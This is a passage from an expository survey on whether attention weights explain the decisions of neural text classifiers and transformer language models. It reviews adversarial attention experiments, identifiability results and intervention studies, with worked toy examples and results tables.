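Decisions flipped latest in the models with recurrent encoders, much sooner with convolutional encoders, and soonest with no encoder. The differences were clearest in the flat models. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few telling words across the vectors of many others. A convolutional encoder can spread it only to nearby words.

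The toy review shows how spreading a word's influence delays a flip. Suppose the encoder mixes "awful" equally into the other two words, so that the value of "pretty" falls from 4 to 0.5 and that of "service" from −1 to −2, while the attention weights stay the same. The average is then −2.44, and the review has a 0.08 probability of being positive. Setting the attention weight of "awful" to zero raises this only to 0.21, so the prediction stays negative. Deleting the word from the text would still raise it to 0.585, which makes the prediction positive. The model depends on "awful" as much as before, but zeroing a single attention weight no longer removes the word's influence.

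The single-removal results fit this account for reviews but not for topics. These are the percentages of texts in which removing the top item changes the decision, added up from Serrano and Smith's results:

| Dataset | Sentences: recurrent | Sentences: convolutional | Sentences: no encoder | Words: recurrent | Words: convolutional | Words: no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
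| IMDB | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 17.5 | 39.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

A quick flip can also mean that the decision was fragile. Without an encoder, even random removals mostly flipped decisions sooner than with one. Serrano and Smith suggest that "basketball" determines the topic of a question, whereas "like" or "love" barely separates a rating of 8 from a rating of 9, so a small change in the average can change a predicted rating.

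Comparing the rankings within one model largely avoids this problem. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, though the product of the two often did better still. This matches the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their averaging encoder. Attention is a better guide when each vector represents only its own word, but the models without an encoder were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

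### When several sentences are each enough

Redundancy can produce the same null results as spreading. If three sentences of a Yahoo question each show that the topic is sport, removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, even though giving all three equal attention seems about right. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy partly explains why the top sentence so rarely mattered, but they still find the result surprising because most of the texts have ten sentences or fewer.

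Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one cause at a time makes it look as if neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller recommends removing causes in combination, and also adding a candidate cause where it is absent to check whether the effect follows. He notes that the puzzle does not always arise inside large language models, because their components often add to one another's effects instead of duplicating them, in which case each removal makes a measurable difference.

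Texts, however, often repeat themselves. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables, and found that about a fifth of those in their main sample asked for a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. They gave four models six pages at a time and masked parts of those pages. When a copy was present, the models kept 76 to 94 per cent of their correct answers after the marked location was masked, but only 20 to 53 per cent after every known copy was masked. For facts without a copy, masking the one location left between 11 and 33 per cent of answers correct.

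A single removal would have missed the model's dependence on the fact for 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 such answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models. Yuan and colleagues also point out that if two passages state the same fact, masking either one or both together cannot show which one the model used.

So when removing the most attended sentence doesn't change the decision, this is weak evidence against attention, because other sentences may be enough for the same decision. But this redundancy cannot explain why removing text in gradient order so often flipped the decision with fewer removals than removing it in attention order. If three sentences in a text are each enough for the decision, both orders have to remove all three before it flips.

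### Removing sentences from court cases

The same kind of test is now used to check explanations in applied work. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that reads a description of a court case and predicts which statutes are relevant to it. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence of the case and the text of each statute into vectors. The statute's vector supplies the query for attention over the sentences. Each statute has its own attention with three heads, and a classifier uses the three weighted averages to decide whether the statute applies. The model's explanation shows the most attended sentence from each head, so it has at most three sentences. For the Indian statute on cruelty by a husband or his relatives, one explanation consists of two sentences about a man who harassed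 and beat his wife over her dowry.

To test these explanations, Pawar and colleagues removed the displayed sentences and measured how often the model stopped predicting the statute (the necessity factor). They also gave the model only those sentences and measured how often it still predicted the statute (the sufficiency factor). They masked all numbers in the cases beforehand because some descriptions named the relevant statutes.

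| Cases | Predictions | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the penal code | 59,087 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 0.122 | 0.902 |

Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains no information from its neighbours. Deleting a sentence from the case therefore has the same effect as setting its attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest, except in cases longer than 150 sentences, which the model truncates. Serrano and Smith's low bar is nearly the same as the higher one here, because a result about the attention layer is also a result about the sentences of the text.

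It also means that mixing between sentences cannot explain the low necessity in the human rights cases, where removing the explanation left 88 per cent of predictions unchanged. Pawar and colleagues think the reason is that the descriptions are long and repetitive, with an average of about 72 sentences in the test set. The high sufficiency fits this explanation. If a case describes ill-treatment by the police in a dozen places, any one of them may be enough for the prediction, so removing three may not change it.

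The model would also produce these two numbers if it predicted a common article from almost any sentence of a human rights case. This is plausible because the training counted errors on relevant statutes three times as heavily as errors on irrelevant ones, which makes the model more likely to predict that a statute applies. Removing or keeping the same number of randomly chosen sentences, as Serrano and Smith did with single sentences, would distinguish the two explanations, but Pawar and colleagues report no such comparison. The Indian result is somewhat stronger evidence for the attention weights, since removing at most three sentences from cases that average 57 changed 43 per cent of the predictions.

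## Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply: training a whole model to attend differently

Jain and Wallace set their substitute weights directly, one text at a time, so their search could not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to copy a first model's predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than the search had suggested, but still fairly easy on most of their datasets.

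Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute only Jain and Wallace's experiments with substitute weights. They are convinced by the evidence that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance. Their own experiments cover binary classification with recurrent encoders, the only architecture about which Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions.

### Two objections to substitute weights

One objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained layer computes them from the encoder's vectors, and training adjusts this layer together with the encoder and the output layer. People took attention for an explanation because the model had learned to attend to those words. That reason doesn't apply to substitute weights that no model has learned, so Wiegreffe and Pinter don't accept them as equally good explanations.

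The other objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. A binary classifier almost always allows alternatives, because it reduces the whole text to a single number. In the toy review, three weights had to sum to 1 and give an average of −1.88, which leaves one weight free to vary within limits. An IMDb review of average length has 179 weights and the same two conditions, so 177 are free, and Jain and Wallace could choose them separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the CNN questions, which have many possible answers, were much harder to manipulate by shuffling.

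The objection about training calls for a better experiment, which could still produce evidence against attention as an explanation. The objection about uniqueness depends partly on what one wants an explanation to do.

### Does the model need attention at all?

If a model performs as well without learned attention, there is little point in consulting its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each model that gives every position the same weight. They report F1 for the positive class, which combines the share of positive texts that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

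Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, also imposed equal weights, but on models already trained with learned weights. The last column shows how many points this lowered F1 (out of 100).

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with equal weights | Points lost | Points lost when equal weights come after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 6.9 | all (F1 falls to 0) |
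| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They drop the two news datasets from their later experiments and keep SST as a borderline case.

The last column complicates this decision because, on 20 Newsgroups, a model can learn the task without attention, but a model that has learned to use attention depends on it. The equal-weights test therefore shows whether the task requires attention, but not whether a particular model relies on its attention weights. The column is also good evidence for Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that the parts of a model depend on one another, since equal weights lower performance far less when the other parts can adapt to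 them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, which start from different random numbers and so produce somewhat different models even on the same data. They trained eight models with different random seeds and compared the weights text by text. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely from run to run, so the very different substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients seem less remarkable.

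This variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation. If models from two ordinary training runs classify a patient the same way but highlight different words, a doctor who sees one heatmap learns about one training run and perhaps little about the patient's record. *SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, also reports that ordinary attention changes with the random seed.

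### Training the adversary

The main experiment starts with an ordinarily trained base model, b. Wiegreffe and Pinter then train a second model with the same architecture, the adversary a, to minimise this loss over the training texts:

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the two models' outputs, so reducing it brings the adversary's predictions closer to the base model's. The second term lowers the loss as the adversary's attention weights diverge from the base model's. If the adversary puts all its weight on a word to which the base model gave 0.001, the KL divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9. With λ at 0.001, this lowers the loss by 0.0069, as much as bringing the outputs 0.0069 closer would.

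Unlike the search for substitutes, this procedure cannot choose weights for each text separately. One set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text, including test texts that the adversary has never seen. These are some of the results, averaged over the test texts:

| Dataset | λ | JSD between weights | TVD between outputs | F1 of the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
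| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDb | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot these pairs as a curve, with the distance between the weights on the horizontal axis and the distance between the outputs on the vertical axis. If predictions depended closely on the attention weights, even a small change in the weights would change the outputs a lot, and the curve would be concave, rising steeply from the start. If the weights mattered little, the curve would be convex, staying low and turning upwards only near the maximum distance between the weights.

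Most of the curves are convex. On IMDb, the JSD can reach almost 90% of its maximum of 0.693 while the predicted probabilities shift by about two percentage points on average and F1 stays the same. On SST, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 increases the JSD from 0.075 to 0.623 but the TVD only from 0.032 to 0.038. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

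They also think that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy it is. The substitutes from the per-text search lie well below the curves, so they changed the output less for the same movement of the weights. In one heatmap, for an IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

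Diabetes is again the hardest case for an adversary. At a JSD of 0.646, the adversary's F1 is 0.690, lower than the 0.706 of the model with equal weights. The averages understate the difficulty, because about 80 per cent of test patients do not have diabetes. For those who do, the curve is nearly concave. This fits Jain and Wallace's conjecture that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease.

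Tutek and Šnajder reproduced the experiment but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. The adversary is trained on the base model's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it has to reproduce the base model's mistakes. They suspect that this leads it to use the same patterns in the data and therefore to attend to similar words. If so, the curves make attention look harder to change than it is. They also point out that a high JSD is ambiguous. Moving attention from "awful" to "was" can give the same JSD as moving it from "awful" to the equally negative "terrible", but only the first change would make the heatmap misleading.

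### Same predictions, different reasons

Training the adversary also trains its own encoder, so the vectors can change as well as the weights. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested how much this matters by optimising for different attention, once with the base model's parameters kept and once by training a whole new model. On IMDb, both reached a JSD of 0.67, but accuracy was 0.76 with the base model's parameters and 0.90 with the new model, the same as the original model's. They infer that the new model redistributes information among its vectors.

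Tutek and Šnajder found another reason why attention weights can vary so much. Because the output layer is linear, the model's score is an attention-weighted average of the scores that the layer would give each vector on its own. If almost every vector favors the same class, attention can shift almost anywhere without changing the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder turned these separate scores into probabilities. For texts that the base model classified correctly, a single vector gave the right class an average probability of 0.887 on AG News, 0.712 on SST and 0.625 on IMDb.

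They then penalised the encoder for moving a vector far from the original vector of its word. On AG News, the average probability fell to 0.615, and shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while F1 with the learned weights fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. Adding layers to the ordinary encoder made the weights matter less. Imposing equal weights after training lowered the score on IMDb by 10.0 points with one layer and by 1.2 with three. So an adversary's success depends at least as much on how the encoder spreads information as on the attention layer.

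This affects what an adversary can prove. Jacovi and Goldberg say the test assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives the two models different explanations cannot be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumption, and it looks doubtful here. If the adversary's encoder has put the evidence in a different place, the adversary reaches its prediction in a different way, and each set of attention weights could correctly explain its own model.

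Jain and Wallace's substitute weights avoid this difficulty because the encoder stays the same, but they raise a different one because no model produced them. Neither experiment can therefore show that the base model's weights are an incorrect explanation of its output. Together, the experiments show that the output often does not depend on one particular arrangement of attention, whether one changes the weights directly or trains a model to produce different ones.

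Whether that disqualifies attention depends on the kind of explanation wanted. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if people want only a plausible account of a decision, the existence of another account is no objection, and human judges should decide how good each one is. For a faithful account of how the input leads to the output, they grant that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness is well defined. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention does not reveal how its input and output are related. They therefore warn researchers against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

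Requiring an explanation to be unique still seems too strict, since even Jain and Wallace accept that one prediction can have several valid explanations. Alternative attention distributions count against attention as an explanation only when they put their weight on uninformative words like "was", and measuring the distance between distributions cannot identify those cases.

### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

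Wiegreffe and Pinter used one more test to separate good alternatives from bad ones. They took the weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simple classifier like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, which does not mix information between words. The weights stay frozen during both training and testing, and the simple model learns only what to make of each word. If the weights pick out words that are informative in themselves, the simple model should do well. These are its F1 scores with different sets of weights:

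| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performs better with the base model's weights than with weights it learns itself, although the gain on SST is small. On IMDb, the base model's weights bring it level with the full recurrent model. It mostly performs poorly with the adversary's weights, and on SST it scores below the 0.667 it would get by labeling every sentence positive. The exception is the anemia dataset, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think a few telling words in the anemia records make the useful weights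 hard to replace.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter, and that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, because arbitrary weights would be very unlikely to raise the F1 for diabetes from 0.404 to 0.753 in a model that had no part in producing them.

But attention weights that guide the simple model poorly can still be faithful to the model they came from. Suppose an adversary processes "Pretty awful service" and puts all its attention on "pretty", where its encoder has stored the value −1.88. Its output is 0.132, the same as the base model's, and its attention weights correctly show where the average came from. The simple model, given the same weights, fails because it lacks the adversary's encoder and can use only the word "pretty", which appears in both praise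 and complaints. The failure does show that a heatmap over the words would mislead a reader, who has no access to the encoder's vectors either.

Weights that help the simple model are not necessarily faithful, either. They come from a model that has processed the whole text, so they can reveal its prediction. For example, a recurrent model could put its attention on a full stop whenever it classified a review as positive and on a comma whenever it classified one as negative. The simple model would learn what each mark means and score as well as the recurrent one, although neither mark was a reason for the prediction. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes this kind of shortcut, in which later layers get the label from the pattern of the weights instead of from the content they highlight.

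Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, also judge explanations by how well they communicate a classifier's decision to a simpler classifier, and find that attention does better than gradient and erasure methods. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that the same leak affects this comparison. They therefore show a student model the explanations only during training. At test time, the student has to predict the teacher model's answers from the text alone.

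Their teacher was BERT, a transformer, trained on IMDb reviews, and each explanation marked the top tenth of the words. With 2,000 training reviews, a BERT student agreed with the teacher on 92.6 per cent of test reviews without explanations and on 95.2 per cent with explanations from attention. Integrated gradients reached 93.6 per cent, and LIME gave no improvement. A deliberately worthless explanation, which revealed the label by marking the opening words of positive reviews and the words just after them in negative ones, lowered agreement to 88.3 per cent, so leaking the label no longer helped. Attention explanations also helped recurrent students that had no attention layer, so the gain is unlikely to come merely from copying attention weights from teacher to student.

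People did not benefit in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues assigned each of 30 crowdworkers one of three kinds of highlighting and asked them to guess the teacher's answers on new reviews. Those who had seen attention highlights were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who had seen random highlights, but the groups were too small and varied for this difference to be significant.

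*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) runs a more recent version of the test on machine translation. It takes a teacher model's importance scores, computed with different attribution methods, and adds them to the attention of a smaller student transformer. Attention is among the three methods that improve the student's translations most across three language pairs, which suggests that a good guide may share a mechanism with its student. However, the scores depend on the target translation, so they give the student hints about the sentence it has to produce. For this reason, Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the results as relative rankings.

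They also trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores from the source and target sentences. The better it reproduced the highest scores for each target word, the more those scores had helped the student. Attention scores were the easiest to reproduce. Part of attention's advantage as a guide may therefore be that its patterns are easy for transformers to use, which doesn't show that those patterns determined the teacher's output.

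### Do the most attended vectors carry the most information?

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, returned to the dispute using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This measure does not require substitute attention weights or a student model. They estimated it between the encoder's vectors and the model's output to see whether the vectors with the largest attention weights carry the most information about the prediction.

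They ranked the vectors in each text by attention, then pooled the vectors of each rank across all the test texts. To estimate the mutual information, they sorted the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters. They then compared the order of the ranks with the order of the mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks.

With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, τ averaged 0.92. Additive attention scores each vector with a small neural network, while scaled dot-product attention uses a single multiplication. Averaged over all the encoders, τ was 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for dot-product attention. The ranking was also unreliable when the weights were close together, so the order of two words with similar shading in a heatmap means little.

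Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss. The JSD between the adversaries' attention weights and the base model's ranged from 0.194 for tweets about drug side effects to 0.664 for AG News, but τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. The adversaries attended differently, but still to informative vectors. For question answering and SNLI, the loss did not produce different attention, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that binary classification makes alternatives unusually easy to find.

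Two further experiments help explain why the correlation survived. When Wen and colleagues froze the vectors and retrained only the attention layer, τ stayed the same or rose slightly, so the layer can find informative vectors by itself. When they froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, τ fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70. Evidently an encoder does not always move information to where the attention weight is. This is some evidence against Meister and colleagues' account of the adversary, and for the simpler possibility that there were several informative vectors to choose from.

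Wen and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that attention is robust and could serve as a proxy for an explanation. But it also means that their measure gives nearly the same score to two heatmaps that highlight different words for the same prediction, so readers can't use it to decide which heatmap to believe. They also can't learn much from it about any single text, because it pools vectors from the whole test set. And a vector can contain information about the output without having contributed much to it.

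Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the encoder's vectors, not the words. Meister and colleagues compared the two on IMDb and found that attention in an ordinary recurrent model correlated at 0.77 with the gradient-based importance of the vectors, but at only 0.36 with the importance of the words at the same positions.

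## Attention in transformer language models: interventions and learned attribution

Most models in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer near the output, so each prediction came with one set of weights. The smallest GPT-2, a transformer language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and every head computes new weights at every position. For a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes more than 700,000 weights. Simple averages of these weights have mostly been poor explanations, but combinations that account for which heads matter have done much better.

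### What lies between a weight and the output

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vectors it received, so a word's vector can travel from the bottom of the model to the top along this "residual path" without passing through attention. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that in BERT the word at a given position usually remained the largest single contributor to the vector there, although its share shrank with every layer. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms every vector separately. An attention weight describes only how one head mixed the vectors to produce its output, which may be small compared with the vector it is added to.

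Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the words by multiplying the weights of successive layers. Suppose that in the first layer the position of "service" gives 0.6 of its attention to "awful", and in the second layer the position that feeds the classifier gives 0.9 to "service". Rollout credits "awful" with 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 along this route. The usual version first averages each layer's weights with a matrix in which every position attends only to itself, to represent the residual path. That halves both numbers and lowers the credit to 0.135. This assumes that attention and the residual path contribute equally, but the real balance differs between layers and texts. Like a single layer's heatmap, rollout also ignores the value vectors.

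Many heads put much of their weight on attention sinks, which are tokens that contribute little, such as the first token of the text. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so a head can't give every token zero weight. It can still add almost nothing to the residual path by putting most of its weight, say 0.95, on a token whose value vector is near zero.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered an attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a token 95 places back received about an eighth as much attention as one 5 places back. At exactly 100 places, the average jumped to 3.7 times the level at 5, because their sample at that distance included the first token of the text. Someone who took this average at face value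 would conclude that tokens 100 places back were very important to the model. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for substitute weights text by text. For transformers, *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that substitutes must exist once a text is long enough. The output of a head is the matrix product

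A T, where T = E Wᵛ H

Each row of A holds the attention weights for one position. E contains the vectors entering the layer, Wᵛ turns them into value vectors, and H maps the result back to the model's full width. In BERT the value vectors have 64 numbers, so the rank of T is at most 64. When a text has more than 64 tokens, some rows of T are therefore linear combinations of others, and xT = 0 for some non-zero vectors x. Adding such an x to a row of A does not change the output.

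The new weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more condition. With d_s tokens and value vectors of length d_v, at least d_s − d_v − 1 free directions remain. For a text of 128 tokens and value vectors of length 64, that is at least 63 directions. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive.

"Pretty awful service" is a small example of this. It has three words and its values are single numbers, so there is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction, in which the weights on "pretty", "awful" and "service" change in the proportions 1, 2.5 and −3.5. Moving the original weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245 backwards along this direction until the weight on "pretty" reaches zero gives 0, 0.44 and 0.56, the substitute weights from the first toy example.

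The proof guarantees infinitely many alternatives but gives little indication of how different they are. As the paper acknowledges, when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero, so a small change in most directions would make one of them negative. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the argument ignores how the head computes its weights, and that the size of the key vectors also matters. A head scores every token by comparing its key with one query. If the keys have 64 numbers, the head can reach at most a 64-dimensional family of weight patterns, whereas all possible weights over 128 tokens fill 127 dimensions. Many of the alternatives may therefore be weights that no query would produce, which is the objection Wiegreffe and Pinter raised in a different setting.

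*On Identifiability in Transformers* also proposes a remedy, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. On Wikipedia passages, BERT's effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts grew longer. The most striking change was at the separator token that BERT places between segments. Raw attention has a large peak there in the middle layers, but effective attention does not. Clark and colleagues had already suspected from gradients that this attention did nothing. Effective attention also lacks the sharp peaks that raw attention has on punctuation in the last layers. These differences are direct evidence that large weights can be irrelevant to what a layer computes.

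Effective attention is odd as an explanation, though, because it depends on the original weights only through the output they produce. For the toy review, it assigns −0.289 to "pretty", 0.217 to "awful" and 0.072 to "service", and any other weights that give an average of −1.88 would get the same three numbers. These numbers no longer sum to 1, and one is negative.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that attention can serve as an explanation only if the weights are recoverable. They think a faithful explanation should support the claim "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different", which fails if many sets of weights give the same prediction. They accept that this may be harmless in classification, for instance when any one of several passages in a review is enough for the verdict. Their method, efficient attention, adds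 a column of ones to T before removing the inert part, so that the remaining weights sum to 1. The toy weights become 0.044, 0.550 and 0.406, which still give a weighted average of −1.88.

Efficient weights can be negative, although the paper also claims to prove that they cannot. If the toy model had put 0.90 of its attention on "pretty" and 0.05 on each of the other words, the efficient weight of "awful" would be −0.059. Efficient weights therefore do not always have the advantage the paper claims for them over effective attention, which is that they are attention weights in the ordinary sense.

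Their experiments use Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent models, not transformers. Replacing raw weights with efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also report that a base model and its adversary have nearly the same efficient weights, and that replacing each weight with 1 minus itself gives different efficient weights and different predictions. But the distance they use seems to ignore which word each weight belongs to. The distance between the weights and their complements was 0.88 to 0.98 on the four datasets. Comparing the two as unordered lists would give 1 − 2/n for a text of n words, or 0.89 for an average SST sentence and 0.99 for an average IMDb review. By this measure, a heatmap that shades "waste" would count as the same as one that shades "was" equally darkly.

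Even without these problems, efficient attention would still choose its weights by convention. Of all the sets of numbers that sum to 1 and give the same output, it selects the one closest to equal weights. Naim and Asher find that their weights are rather uniform, and use this to explain why models with equal weights perform well. But nothing about the model makes the most uniform set the true reason for its output, and a reader learns very little from a nearly uniform heatmap. Their stronger point is that attention as a whole must matter in any task that requires context, because a transformer without it would have only feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. That leaves open whether anyone can read attention's contribution from the weights.

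### Biasing attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya changed the weights inside working language models. They suspected that function words and punctuation act as relays that carry context through a sentence, and reasoned that more attention to them should then help. Their list contains the articles, ten common prepositions and six punctuation marks. The intervention adds a bias to the scores before softmax:

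A′(q, j) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + B(j))[q, j]

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, d_k is the length of a key, and A′(q, j) is the new weight that position q gives to token j. The bias B(j) equals δ if token j is on the list and 0 otherwise. On English Wikipedia text, Dangal and Shakya tried values of δ from 0.1 to 2 and applied the same bias in every head of every layer.

At δ = 2, they report, the mean attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on behaviour were small or harmful. In this table, positive numbers are improvements:

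| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement; at best +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | From +2.82 at 15 tokens to −1.53 at 40 tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse at every δ tried; as much as −5.03 at 10 tokens |

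Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. Their experiment usefully checks that attention changed before testing whether behaviour did. However, the percentage points refer to "degradation", which the paper defines by formula only for attention, so it is unclear what a change of 2.82 points means for the model's predictions. The worst result for LLaMA-3B also came with the smallest bias, 0.1, which raises a function word's share of attention relative to other words by only about 10%. With two seeds, that may well be noise, and Dangal and Shakya call the result preliminary.

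The check on attention is also less reassuring than it looks. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's exponentiated attention score by 7.4. In a head where function words held 40 per cent of the attention, this would raise their share to 83 per cent, doubling each weight. For the weights to rise by only 16 to 24 per cent, function words would already have had to hold about four-fifths of the attention. The starting value given for OPT, 0.0113, also equals the paper's average for all tokens at a distance of five, so the measurement may have included tokens that received no bias. Dangal and Shakya checked the redistribution only at that distance. They concede that an attention sink could have absorbed the bias at 40 to 90 tokens, where the missing improvement matters most for their relay theory.

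If the attention did move as intended, the null result would show that raising attention to a whole class of words everywhere at once does not improve these models, but not that individual attention weights are irrelevant. Some heads may use function words to track grammar, while others may need to attend to names instead. A uniform bias toward function words would help the first group and disrupt the second, and the two effects could cancel out.

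We would also expect no improvement from a well-trained model, however much its attention matters. If slightly more attention to function words improved next-word prediction, the model would probably have learned to attend to them more during training. The absence of clear harm in GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B is more informative, because a strong bias should damage a model whose predictions depend closely on the total attention that function words receive.

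Function words did matter in other tests. When Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions before a target word with newlines, OPT's probability for that word usually fell by more than when they replaced the same number of content words. Adding commas near clause boundaries also lowered the target's probability much less than adding random content words did. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the drops were 0.007 for commas and 0.029 for random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through the information in their vectors and not through the attention they receive. They argue that a new comma creates a new vector, while the bias only redirects attention to vectors that are already fixed.

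This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The bias acts in every layer, so from the second layer onwards it changes the vectors too. The added commas were also in more natural places than the random words.

Dangal and Shakya present a retrieval test as further evidence. Each model read four invented facts about people with rare names and had to rank the right name above the other three, which random guessing would achieve about 25 per cent of the time. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in LLaMA-1B, so the fall in attention would predict OPT's better result, although Dangal and Shakya say it would predict the opposite. The results within each model support their argument better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0 to 84.0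 per cent as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, although its attention declined. But changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

All four are base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and the texts had at most 512 tokens. Dangal and Shakya also averaged attention over all heads, which they acknowledge hides differences between heads.

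### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from those differences. Their method, AT2, learns how far each head's attention predicts the effect of removing a piece of text. It is meant for questions such as which sentences of an article a language model used when it wrote a particular sentence of its summary. The pieces of text that might have been used are called sources, and the score of a source s is

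score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh × a_ℓh(s)

where a_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h of layer ℓ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. The coefficient θ_ℓh says how much that head counts. Each model has one set of coefficients, which stays the same for every text.

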